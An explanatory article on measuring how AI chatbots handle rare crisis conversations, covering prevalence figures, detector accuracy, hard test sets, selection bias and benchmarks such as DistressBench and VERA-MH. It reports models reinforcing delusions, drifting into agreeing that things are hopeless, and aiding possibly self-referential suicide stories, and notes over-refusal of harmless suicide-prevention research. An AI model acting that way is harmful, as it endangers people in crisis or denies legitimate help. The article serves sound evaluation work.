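# Measuring how AI models handle rare crisis conversations

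## How rare crisis conversations are, and the terms for measuring them

People mostly use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for writing, practical advice and looking things up, but some also write to them during a mental health emergency. A *crisis conversation* is one in which the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions), mania (abnormally high mood and energy) or a similar emergency. Developers need to know how often their models handle these conversations badly, but this is hard to find out, largely because crisis conversations make up such a small part of *production traffic*, the real conversations people have with a deployed model.

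### OpenAI's estimates

The figures that most writers on the subject use come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post of October 27, 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania the estimates were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. (The post's main news was a large drop in bad replies. The prevalence figures came along as context.)

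ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations that indicate suicidal plans or intent, and about 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap, because OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk. The number of people in at least one group is therefore between about 1.2 million, if everyone with signs of psychosis or mania is also in the suicide group, and about 1.76 million, if nobody is.

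OpenAI warned that these estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve and as its users change, and that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot because the events are so uncommon.

The user base has grown since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million a week in February, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put it at more than one billion in September. If the 2025 shares still held, a billion users would include 1.5 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the shares have changed. Platformer hoped in October 2025 that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year. The February update gave a new user count but no new rates, and no developer appears to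 have published a newer estimate of this kind. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November paper on how people with suicidal thoughts use chatbots, still relies on the 0.15% figure from 2025.

Incident reports do not provide the missing figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines how many conversations per year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user who came to it for support. Its search for matching incidents in 2025 found six individual cases, three reports of safety tests, and three composite stories, one of which was OpenAI's statement about its users. The search found no public source with complete data on how many of these support conversations take place or how many go wrong.

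### Users, conversations and messages

Each of OpenAI's percentages has its own denominator, and so do the figures from other studies. Suppose someone has ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, with ten messages in each, and mentions suicide in four messages of a single conversation. A study could correctly count that week as one user out of one, one conversation out of ten, or four messages out of a hundred.

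A simple relation connects the rate per user with the rate per message:

share of messages = share of users × (crisis messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

OpenAI describes signs of psychosis and mania in nearly the same words for its user and message counts, so the two can be compared. The message share is a seventh of the user share, which means that an affected user sends about one seventh as many crisis messages in a week as an average user sends messages of any sort. This estimate is rough, since rounding alone (0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%) allows any value from about a fifteenth to a quarter. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Converting either figure into a rate per conversation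 would require knowing how many conversations people have and how long the crisis conversations last.

The time window matters as much as the unit. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 10.8% did so weekly and another 5.8% daily or almost daily, so about 3% of all respondents do it in a typical week. OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% could mean a yearly rate anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people are in crisis every week, to 7.8%, if they are entirely different people each week. Platformer compares OpenAI's numbers with an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's figure is a weekly rate of explicit planning or intent in chats around the world, while the other is a yearly rate of serious thoughts in one age group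 in one country, so the gap between them doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy or unusually reticent.

The measured rate also depends on how the event is defined. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to label 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. In 0.21% of them, an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. They recommend that developers and researchers report crisis conversations separately from clinically framed ones and from general emotional talk. That seems right, and it would prevent a good deal of confusion.

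The distinctions within the crisis category are also narrow. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, sorts risk into levels. Level 1 includes a past wish to be dead that is clearly over, and Level 2 includes a present one. Levels 3 and 4, the active crises, require signs such as planning or preparation. The rules treat self-harm without intent to die separately, and they do not flag a user who has urges but is resisting them and has ways to cope. Counting from Level 2 instead of Level 3 will produce a larger number, perhaps much larger, since the same rules describe passive thoughts of death as common in therapy.

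Similar figures can therefore measure different things. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was undermining users' own judgment. One such pattern, "reality distortion", appeared in 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. That is 0.077%, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania. But Anthropic counted conversations based on what passed between user and model, whereas OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) also mistakenly includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI estimated them separately.

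### Reply, detection and later harm

People who worry about chatbots and crisis usually ask whether the model replied well, whether a detector flagged the crisis, or whether the person will later come to harm. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A model can give a careful, kind reply to a suicidal user whom no detector flagged, or reply badly to a message that a detector did flag. Someone can get a good reply and a hotline number and still be hurt the following week, or get a terrible reply and come to no harm.

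To measure reply quality, researchers count *failures*, which are replies that break the standard a developer or clinicians have set for the situation. They normally count by *turn*, meaning one reply by the model. Failures are rare in production traffic as a whole. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm failures and 5.2 mental health failures per 100,000 turns for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model in March 2026. Failures could still be common within crisis conversations, and that is the rate a person in crisis would care about. Dividing these numbers by OpenAI's message shares from 2025 wouldn't give that rate, because Williams and colleagues counted the model's turns in a filtered part of the traffic, five months later, and under different definitions.

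For detection, the rare event is the crisis itself, and a detector can err by missing a crisis or raising a false alarm. Anthropic's account of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm separates detection from reply quality. Anthropic scores Claude's replies on test conversations, and it also runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans live conversations and shows a banner with crisis resources when it flags one. Anthropic publishes the reply scores but gives no figures for how many crises the classifier catches or how many of its alarms are false. The classifier is also designed to flag fictional scenarios centered on suicide. Flagging a novelist's conversation about such a scenario is therefore correct for Anthropic's purpose of offering resources, but it would be a false alarm if someone used the same flags to count people at risk.

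Later harm means a suicide attempt, a death or some other injury after the conversation. It is far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so it is rare even among people who have crisis conversations. A transcript rarely shows whether it happened, and none of the percentages in OpenAI's post measures it. Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict later harm, and their results bear on how useful any warning from a chatbot can be.

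### Base rate, sensitivity, specificity and PPV

Four terms from medical testing help describe how well a detector does on rare events. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of users, conversations or messages in which the event occurs. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true ones. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision".

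If 500 of a million messages are true cases, the base rate is 0.05%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 475 of the 500 and misses 25. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, or 9,995 false alarms. Of the 10,470 flagged messages, 475 are true cases, so the PPV is about 4.5%, or about one true case in every 22 flagged messages.

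| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 475 | 9,995 | about 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 475 | about 1,000 | about 32% |
| 99.99% | 475 | about 100 | about 83% |

Improving the PPV depends almost entirely on raising specificity. Raising sensitivity to 100% while specificity stays at 99% would increase the PPV only from 4.5% to 4.8%, because it would catch 25 more true cases but leave the many false alarms from ordinary messages unchanged. In practice, raising specificity usually lowers sensitivity, since a detector tuned to flag fewer messages tends to miss more true cases.

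Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the detector labels correctly, is close to useless here because a detector that never flags anything scores higher than the one with 99% specificity. It labels 99.95% of the million messages correctly, compared with 99.0%.

PPV also depends on how common true cases are among the messages being screened. At 99% specificity, the same detector would have a PPV of about 99% on a test collection in which half the messages were true cases, compared with 4.5% in the example. PPV falls further for rarer events. At OpenAI's figure of 0.01% for psychosis and mania, a million messages contain only 100 true cases, and even 99.9% specificity gives a PPV of about 9%.

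In a footnote to the October 2025 post, OpenAI notes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that never misses a case and has 99.9% specificity would flag the one sick person in 10,000 and about ten healthy ones. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania are equally rare, appearing in one message in 10,000. It writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

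McBain and colleagues checked their detector against human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 67%. These figures imply that about one in ten of the conversations was a true case. In traffic where only one in a hundred was, the same detector would have a PPV of about 15%.

The same problem affects prevalence estimates, because counting crisis messages requires detecting them. In the million-message example, a developer who only counted flags would report a prevalence of 1.05% with the 99% specificity detector, which is 21 times the true figure. With the 99.99% detector, the reported prevalence would be a little under 0.06%, which is nearly right, even though the two specificities differ by less than one percentage point. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. In its post, OpenAI does not give error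 rates for the detector behind its figures or say whether it made such a correction, so an outsider cannot tell how far the true share of messages might be from 0.05%, or in which direction.

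## How hard test sets are built and scored

Ordinary health tests contain too few crisis conversations to show how a model handles them. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public test sets and found 73 that involved suicidal thoughts and 36 that involved self-harm. A model could get all of these wrong and lose only about half a percentage point from its overall score. Most of these questions came from posts on a medical forum, and only 14 were in the newer sets that include back-and-forth conversation. Developers and researchers therefore build *hard test sets* by collecting or writing crisis conversations, usually ones they expect models to handle badly.

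### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI calls its hard test sets Production Benchmarks and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Earlier sets covered self-harm and other topics such as extremism. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added one for mental health, meaning signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and another for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

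To build a set, OpenAI searches production traffic for the kinds of conversation in which its existing models gave poor replies. It describes the test conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data", which does not make clear whether they are verbatim or edited. The model under test receives a conversation up to a certain point and writes the next reply. A *grader*, here a second language model, then checks that reply against OpenAI's policy for the topic. The score is the share of replies that contain nothing the policy disallows, so 0.93 means 7% of replies failed.

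A reply can therefore pass by doing nothing forbidden, even if it isn't warm, useful, or what a clinician would have written.

OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the product's system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen the model's output. This makes sense if the aim is to improve the model, but ChatGPT users also get the safeguards, so they may see fewer failures than the model would produce by itself. The tests for users under 18 are an exception, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports those scores from runs with the age protections on.

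Before the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI used easier test sets called Standard evaluations. It moved away from them because they had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored so close to 100% that there was little left to measure. If two models each pass about 99.5% of 1,000 prompts, each fails only about five, and luck could easily account for any difference between them. A set that models fail 10% or 20% of the time produces far more failures to compare, so real progress shows up sooner.

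Scores on hard test sets don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns with each set of results that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." A 7% failure rate on the self-harm set does not mean that ChatGPT fails in 7% of conversations about self-harm, let alone 7% of all conversations.

OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable because its policies, graders and data change over time. In October 2025, the updated GPT-5 scored 0.933 on the set for self-harm intent. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a score of 0.934 on self-harm for a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.3 Instant, a model from between the two, scored only 0.846 in the August table. Either the models got worse and then recovered, or the test got harder, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which. Comparisons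 within the August table are more reliable because OpenAI reran the older models for it.

### Newer scores, and risk that builds up over a conversation

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation in its system card. According to *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on that card, gore is the only category of hard cases that Astra has not saturated. If so, the hard sets are becoming less useful for comparing models, as the easy ones did, and OpenAI will need to collect harder conversations.

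The August results for GPT-5.6 Sol show roughly what level Astra had to match. OpenAI ran all the models at their lowest reasoning setting because most people use them that way.

| Share of replies that passed | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
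| Mental health, simulated conversations | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |

The "fixed conversations" are the Production Benchmarks, where the model writes one reply to an existing conversation. These tests miss failures that emerge over several replies. For example, a model might answer the first alarming message well but, thirty messages later, start agreeing with the user that things are hopeless. OpenAI therefore also runs simulated conversations, in which an artificial user responds to the model's replies and deliberately makes things difficult. The grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that pass.

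Because 90.1% is a share of replies, it is a poor guide to how many conversations went entirely well. If each conversation had ten replies and failures were spread at random, about 65% of conversations would include at least one failure. If the failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, about 10% would. Both products would get the same score, though they would be very different for people in crisis.

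The failure rate in simulated self-harm conversations tripled between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase that OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on live traffic. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Astra then improved on Sol for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

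Some conversations are difficult because no single message reveals the user's intent. A message about finding a new home for a dog is unremarkable by itself, but it may be a warning sign if the user wrote an hour earlier that nobody would miss them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the intent is clear only from the whole conversation. It also ran them with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these sets.

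### Tests that score what a good reply contains

Researchers outside the large developers have tended to ask for more than the absence of forbidden content, and their results look rather different.

For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, such as whether the reply recognizes the danger or points to a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is the weight of the criteria that the reply meets divided by the total weight. For example, if the weights are 20, 10, 5 and 5, a reply that misses only the second criterion gets 30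 out of 40, or 75%. Three language models judge whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, the median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%. Muse Spark 1.2 met every item on the list in 40.4% of conversations, compared with 2.3% for the median model.

The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those on not moralizing, but only 70.3% of those on pointing to practical help and 46.0% of those on calming the situation down. Most of these models would have scored close to perfect on a test that counted only harmful replies.

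Rein and colleagues put most emphasis on the gap between recognizing a crisis and acting on it. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one required step on crisis resources. Most of those replies still offered some way to reach human help, but not everything the clinician had specified. In 18% of these incomplete cases, the final reply offered no way to reach human help, and in 5.5% the model offered none at any point. These are about 6% and 2% of all recognized crises, and even 2% is concerning given that the model had understood the situation.

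The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but a language model drafted them with access to the finished checklist, and the clinicians then revised them. This almost guaranteed a score near 100%, so it isn't a fair measure of how a clinician would score in a live chat.

DistressBench is also limited, like OpenAI's fixed conversations, because the user's messages in its multi-turn cases stay the same whatever the model writes. The model writes every reply afresh, but only the last one counts toward the score, and nearly all of these cases have just three user messages. Models averaged 68.5% on the multi-turn cases and 74.2% on single messages.

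Simulated users avoid the problem of the fixed script. For *VERA-MH*, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 personas who differ in age, circumstances and how open they are about their thoughts. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten are at no risk, as a control. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested.

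A second language model then judges each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to the proper limits of an AI. For each point, the model works through narrow questions, mostly yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults, and stops at the first fault it finds. The result on each point is "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", and Belli and colleagues don't combine these into a single score. The model judges only the chatbot's text, so a pop-up with a hotline number earns no credit. The method is useful to developers because they can see which question a conversation failed on.

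*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 models on the same 200 cases, using 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting. The cases cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes several at once, and 40 involve no risk. A language model plays the user for up to 20 turns, and the risk may emerge only gradually.

Anthropic scores Claude's replies on its own test conversations, while K-Bench tests Claude and its rivals on the same cases. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, at 96.1 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 99.0. As in DistressBench, models did best where they mainly had to avoid mistakes. They averaged 99.8 on clinical judgment and 79.9 on exploring risk, which means finding out what the user is thinking of doing, how soon, and what might hold them back. Exploring risk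 accounted for most of the difference between models, with scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1.

It is hard to say how closely simulated users resemble real people in crisis. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time, put their feelings between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely, so Belli and colleagues changed the instructions to stop this. Vowels and colleagues found that the language of their simulated users overlapped substantially with that of real users, but the real conversations came from studies that excluded anyone at risk. The comparison could therefore show only that simulated and real users write similarly when they are not in crisis.

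These groups also differ in how much they make public. VERA-MH is fully public, so anyone can check it and any developer can train a model to do well on it. Half of DistressBench's conversations are private, as are K-Bench's working materials. Outsiders can't train on OpenAI's own sets, but OpenAI writes that its simulated conversations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance". When a developer uses a test to guide training, the score will probably improve somewhat faster than the behavior it is meant to measure.

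### How far clinicians agree

All of these scores depend on someone's judgment of what a good reply is, and clinicians don't fully agree on that. The clinicians who rated model replies for OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

Other studies report higher figures, though they do not all measure the same thing. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested an earlier version of VERA-MH by having three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on its five points. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases, and in nearly all the rest two agreed against one. That works out to about 83% agreement between any two clinicians. (The same clinicians gave mixed verdicts on how realistic the simulated users were.)

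Bentley and colleagues summarize the agreement as 0.77, which looks like OpenAI's 77% but is a different kind of number. It corrects for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The clinicians in DistressBench reached an agreement of 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two clinicians each pass half of all replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 75% gives a corrected value of only 0.5. If they each pass 90% of replies, chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

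The correction matters because raw agreement is highest where nearly everything passes. In K-Bench, clinicians agreed on 89.4% of items overall, and on 98.2% of the items about clinical judgment, where hardly any model makes a mistake. They chose the same severity level for a user's suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed least on whether a reply had recognized the crisis. Rein and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, which did not specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could show understanding in other ways.

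The automated graders agreed with the clinicians' consensus more closely than individual clinicians agreed with each other. In K-Bench, the grader matched the consensus on 94.2% of items. This comparison favors the graders, because a consensus smooths out the quirks of individual raters and is easier to match than any one of them. The result still suggests that the graders apply the clinicians' standard about as well as one could ask. But a grader can't settle cases that divide the clinicians, and a hard test set is likely to contain many. When a model fails 7% of such a set, some of the failures are probably replies that another competent clinician would have passed.

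### The selection effect

A test built from one model's failures is biased against that model in a comparison with its successor, even if the grader is perfect.

Suppose a developer runs an old model once on each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the ones it fails as a hard test set. The model fails 90% of the time on 100 of the prompts, which happen to involve its particular weaknesses, and 10% of the time on the other 900. Each group produces about 90 failures, so the hard test set contains about 180 prompts, or 18% of the original set.

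Now run the old model again on the set. Language models don't give the same reply every time, so it won't fail all 180. It fails about 81 of the 90 prompts from its weak spots and about 9 of the other 90, which makes 90 failures, or 50%. (Half the failures have gone away without any change to the model. Anyone who compared the new model with the old model's original replies, all of which were failures by construction, would count this as progress too.)

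A new model with no particular weak spots fails 18% of the time on every prompt. Across the full 1,000 prompts, it has the same failure rate as the old model. On the test set, it still fails 18% of the time while the old model fails 50%, so the new model's failure rate there is 64% lower.

| | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 18% | 18% | none |
| The 180 prompts that the old model failed | 50% | 18% | 64% |

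The new model has simply moved its failures to prompts that the old model usually got right, and the test set contains few of those. In general, a model's expected failure rate on such a set is a weighted average of its failure rates on all the prompts, where each prompt's weight is the old model's failure rate on it:

failure rate on the set = average of (old model's rate × tested model's rate) ÷ average of old model's rate

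The prompts with the greatest weight are by definition the ones the old model handles worst. The more a new model's weak prompts differ from the old model's, the less this weighting counts against it.

The size of the effect depends on how similar the two models' weak spots are. If the new model had the same weak spots but failed half as often everywhere (45% on the 100 prompts and 5% on the 900), it would score 25% on the set against the old model's 50%, which matches the true reduction of 50% across all 1,000 prompts. The effect also depends on which model's failures the developer collects. If the developer had built the set from the failures of the model that fails 18% of the time on everything, the set would have been a random sample of the 1,000 prompts, and both models would have scored 18%.

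OpenAI's October 2025 results look consistent with selection playing some part. OpenAI had just built its mental health and emotional reliance test sets around failures of its existing models, and it ran the August version of GPT-5 on them retrospectively. The self-harm sets were already in use when that version came out.

| Test set | Failures, August model | Failures, October model | Relative reduction |
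|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new set) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new set) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent (older set) | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions (older set) | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

The reductions on the new sets are about twice as large. The choice of prompts can't fully explain this, since OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these problems and the older sets had less room for improvement. It's unclear how many of the failures in the new sets came from the August model and how many from earlier ones. A fall from 72.7% to 7.4% almost certainly reflects a real improvement, but the table alone doesn't show how much of the difference between the 90% and 47% reductions comes from better replies and how much from the choice of prompts.

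The same thing happens with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about severe violence, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 48.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.3%. OpenAI points out that low scores are expected for the older models because the prompts were designed to work on earlier GPT models. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* describes Astra's advantage as getting to "move last".

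The bias should shrink when neither model being compared supplied the failures, although a model that closely resembles its predecessors will still be at some disadvantage. DistressBench and K-Bench largely avoid the problem because their designers wrote the cases from clinical knowledge instead of picking them from one model's mistakes. This makes them fairer for ranking models, but their scores don't estimate how often a model fails in real use, because the cases aren't a random sample of what people write to chatbots.

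## What a drop in failures on a hard test set implies for all traffic

Suppose a developer reports that a new model fails 61% less often on a hard test set. Bad replies to people in crisis may have fallen by 61%, by much less, or not at all, depending on how the model handles conversations outside the test set.

### The weighting formula

Suppose we sort crisis conversations into kinds, such as hard ones like those in the test set and ordinary ones. Each kind adds its share of traffic times its failure rate to the total:

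overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share of traffic × failure rate)

Take 100,000 crisis conversations, of which 2% are hard. The old model fails in 23% of the hard ones and 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The new model fails in only 9% of the hard ones and does no better or worse on the rest. (The 23% and 9% come from OpenAI's self-harm test of October 2025, and the other numbers are only for illustration.)

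| | Conversations | Old failures | New failures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,000 | 460 | 180 | 61% |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 490 | 490 | none |
| All | 100,000 | 950 | 670 | 29% |

The overall reduction is less than half of the reduction on hard conversations. To get it directly, count the failures that the new model avoids. For each kind, that is the number of old failures times the relative reduction. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of old failures gives:

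overall relative reduction = sum over all kinds of (share of old failures × relative reduction)

Hard conversations produced 460 of the 950 old failures, or 48%, and 48% of 61% is 29%.

The weights are shares of the old failures, which can be very different from shares of traffic. Weighting by traffic here would give an overall reduction of 1.2% (2% of 61%), which is far too low. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, prove the same rule for medical treatments and note that weighting by share of the population generally gives the wrong answer, except in special cases such as when the treatment has the same relative effect in every group. In their example, a drug lowers a risk by 75% in men and 33% in women, who each make up half the population. A plain average gives 54%, but the true figure is 57%, because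 men had the higher starting risk. The error is small because the starting risks are similar (80% for men and 60% for women). In the crisis example, the old model fails 46 times as often on hard conversations as on ordinary ones, so the choice of weights matters much more.

Failures across all traffic fall by about the same proportion as on the test set if every kind of conversation improves by that proportion, or if the tested kind accounted for nearly all of the old failures. Other combinations could produce the same number, but only by coincidence. The test set alone can't show whether either condition holds. In the next table, the failure rate on hard conversations always falls from 23% to 9%, and only the rate on ordinary conversations varies.

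| Failure rate on ordinary conversations, both models | Old failures | New failures | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 460 | 180 | 61% |
| 0.05% | 509 | 229 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 950 | 670 | 29% |
| 2% | 2,420 | 2,140 | 12% |

If a model fails in 2% of ordinary conversations, and these make up 98% of the total, then most of its failures occur in ordinary conversations, even though a 2% failure rate would look excellent on a hard test set. Lowering the failure rate on hard cases does little to prevent those failures.

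The formula also assumes that the mix of conversations stays the same. If hard conversations grew from 2% to 3% of the total while the developer was switching models, the new model would produce 755 failures instead of 670, and a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of 21% instead of 29%.

### When ordinary conversations get worse

If the new model's failure rate on ordinary conversations rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, it fails in 784 of them. Adding the 180 hard failures gives 964, which is 14 more than the old model had, even though failures on the hard test set fell by 61%. The break-even rate is a little under 0.79%, so an increase of less than a third of a percentage point cancels the whole gain.

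A small side effect could cause this. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* warns of the same problem in medicine, where a treatment that does even a little harm may have a different net relative benefit for high-risk and low-risk patients. Suppose a new model fixed 64% of the old failures in both hard and ordinary conversations, but made a new mistake in 0.6% of each. It would fail in about 9% of hard conversations and 0.8% of ordinary ones, as in the example. The new mistake would barely change the failure rate on the hard test set, because the model's other failures there are far more common.

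Anthropic may have seen a side effect of this kind when it compared two of its models on single messages about suicide and self-harm. Failures on clearly risky requests fell from 2.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Refusals of harmless requests, for example about research on suicide prevention, rose from 0% to 0.075%, though a rise that small could be chance. At these rates, the newer model makes more mistakes in total if harmless requests outnumber clearly risky ones by more than about 19 to 1. But a needless refusal usually does far less damage than a harmful answer to someone in crisis, so that wouldn't make it a worse model. The formula is only useful when the failures it adds up are about equally serious.

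There is some evidence that scores on hard test sets can be poor predictors of how behavior changes in real use. Williams and colleagues found that, among types of misbehavior whose rate in real use changed a lot, hard-set scores predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a method that replays real conversations.

### Whether all kinds improve equally

Anthropic ran the same models on three tests, which shows how much the relative reduction in failures varies between them. The first used single messages with clear risk, the second used longer conversations, and the third had the models continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. In the third test, the model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

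| Test | Opus 4.1 failures | Sonnet 4.5 failures | Reduction | Opus 4.5 failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, clear risk | 2.8% | 1.3% | 54% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Longer conversations | 44% | 22% | 50% | 14% | 68% |
| Continuing real conversations | 64% | 27% | 58% | 9% | 86% |

Sonnet 4.5 cut failures by roughly half on every test, even though the old failure rate ranged from 2.8% to 64%. Developers could apply the reduction measured on a hard test set to the rest of their traffic with some confidence if models were always this consistent, but Opus 4.5's reduction ranges from 50% to 86%. Someone who had seen only Opus 4.5's result on the third test would have expected far too much improvement on single messages.

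OpenAI's self-harm results vary too. In its October 2025 post, failures fell by 61% between two versions of GPT-5. On the two self-harm sets in its system card addendum, they fell by 47% and 44% between the same two models.

The best evidence on differences between kinds of conversation probably comes from an August 2026 evaluation by Transluce, an independent research lab. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users in crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and scored them for 14 behaviors. Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and the newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Models improved less in ambiguous cases. Recent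 models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide.

That pattern is a reason for caution in extrapolating from any test set made up mainly of obvious emergencies. Once the obvious failures are fixed, ambiguous cases make up a larger share of the failures that remain, so the weights for the next comparison also change.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

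OpenAI said its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its desired behavior by 65–80%. The announcement contains three sets of results, which don't all compare the update with the same earlier model.

| Topic | Automated test: pass rate, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on that test | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | Production traffic: estimated fall since August GPT-5 |
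|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% (630 replies) | 65%, including other new safeguards |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% (677 replies) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% (507 replies) | about 80% |

(The system card's less rounded scores give 90% and 95% for the last two topics.)

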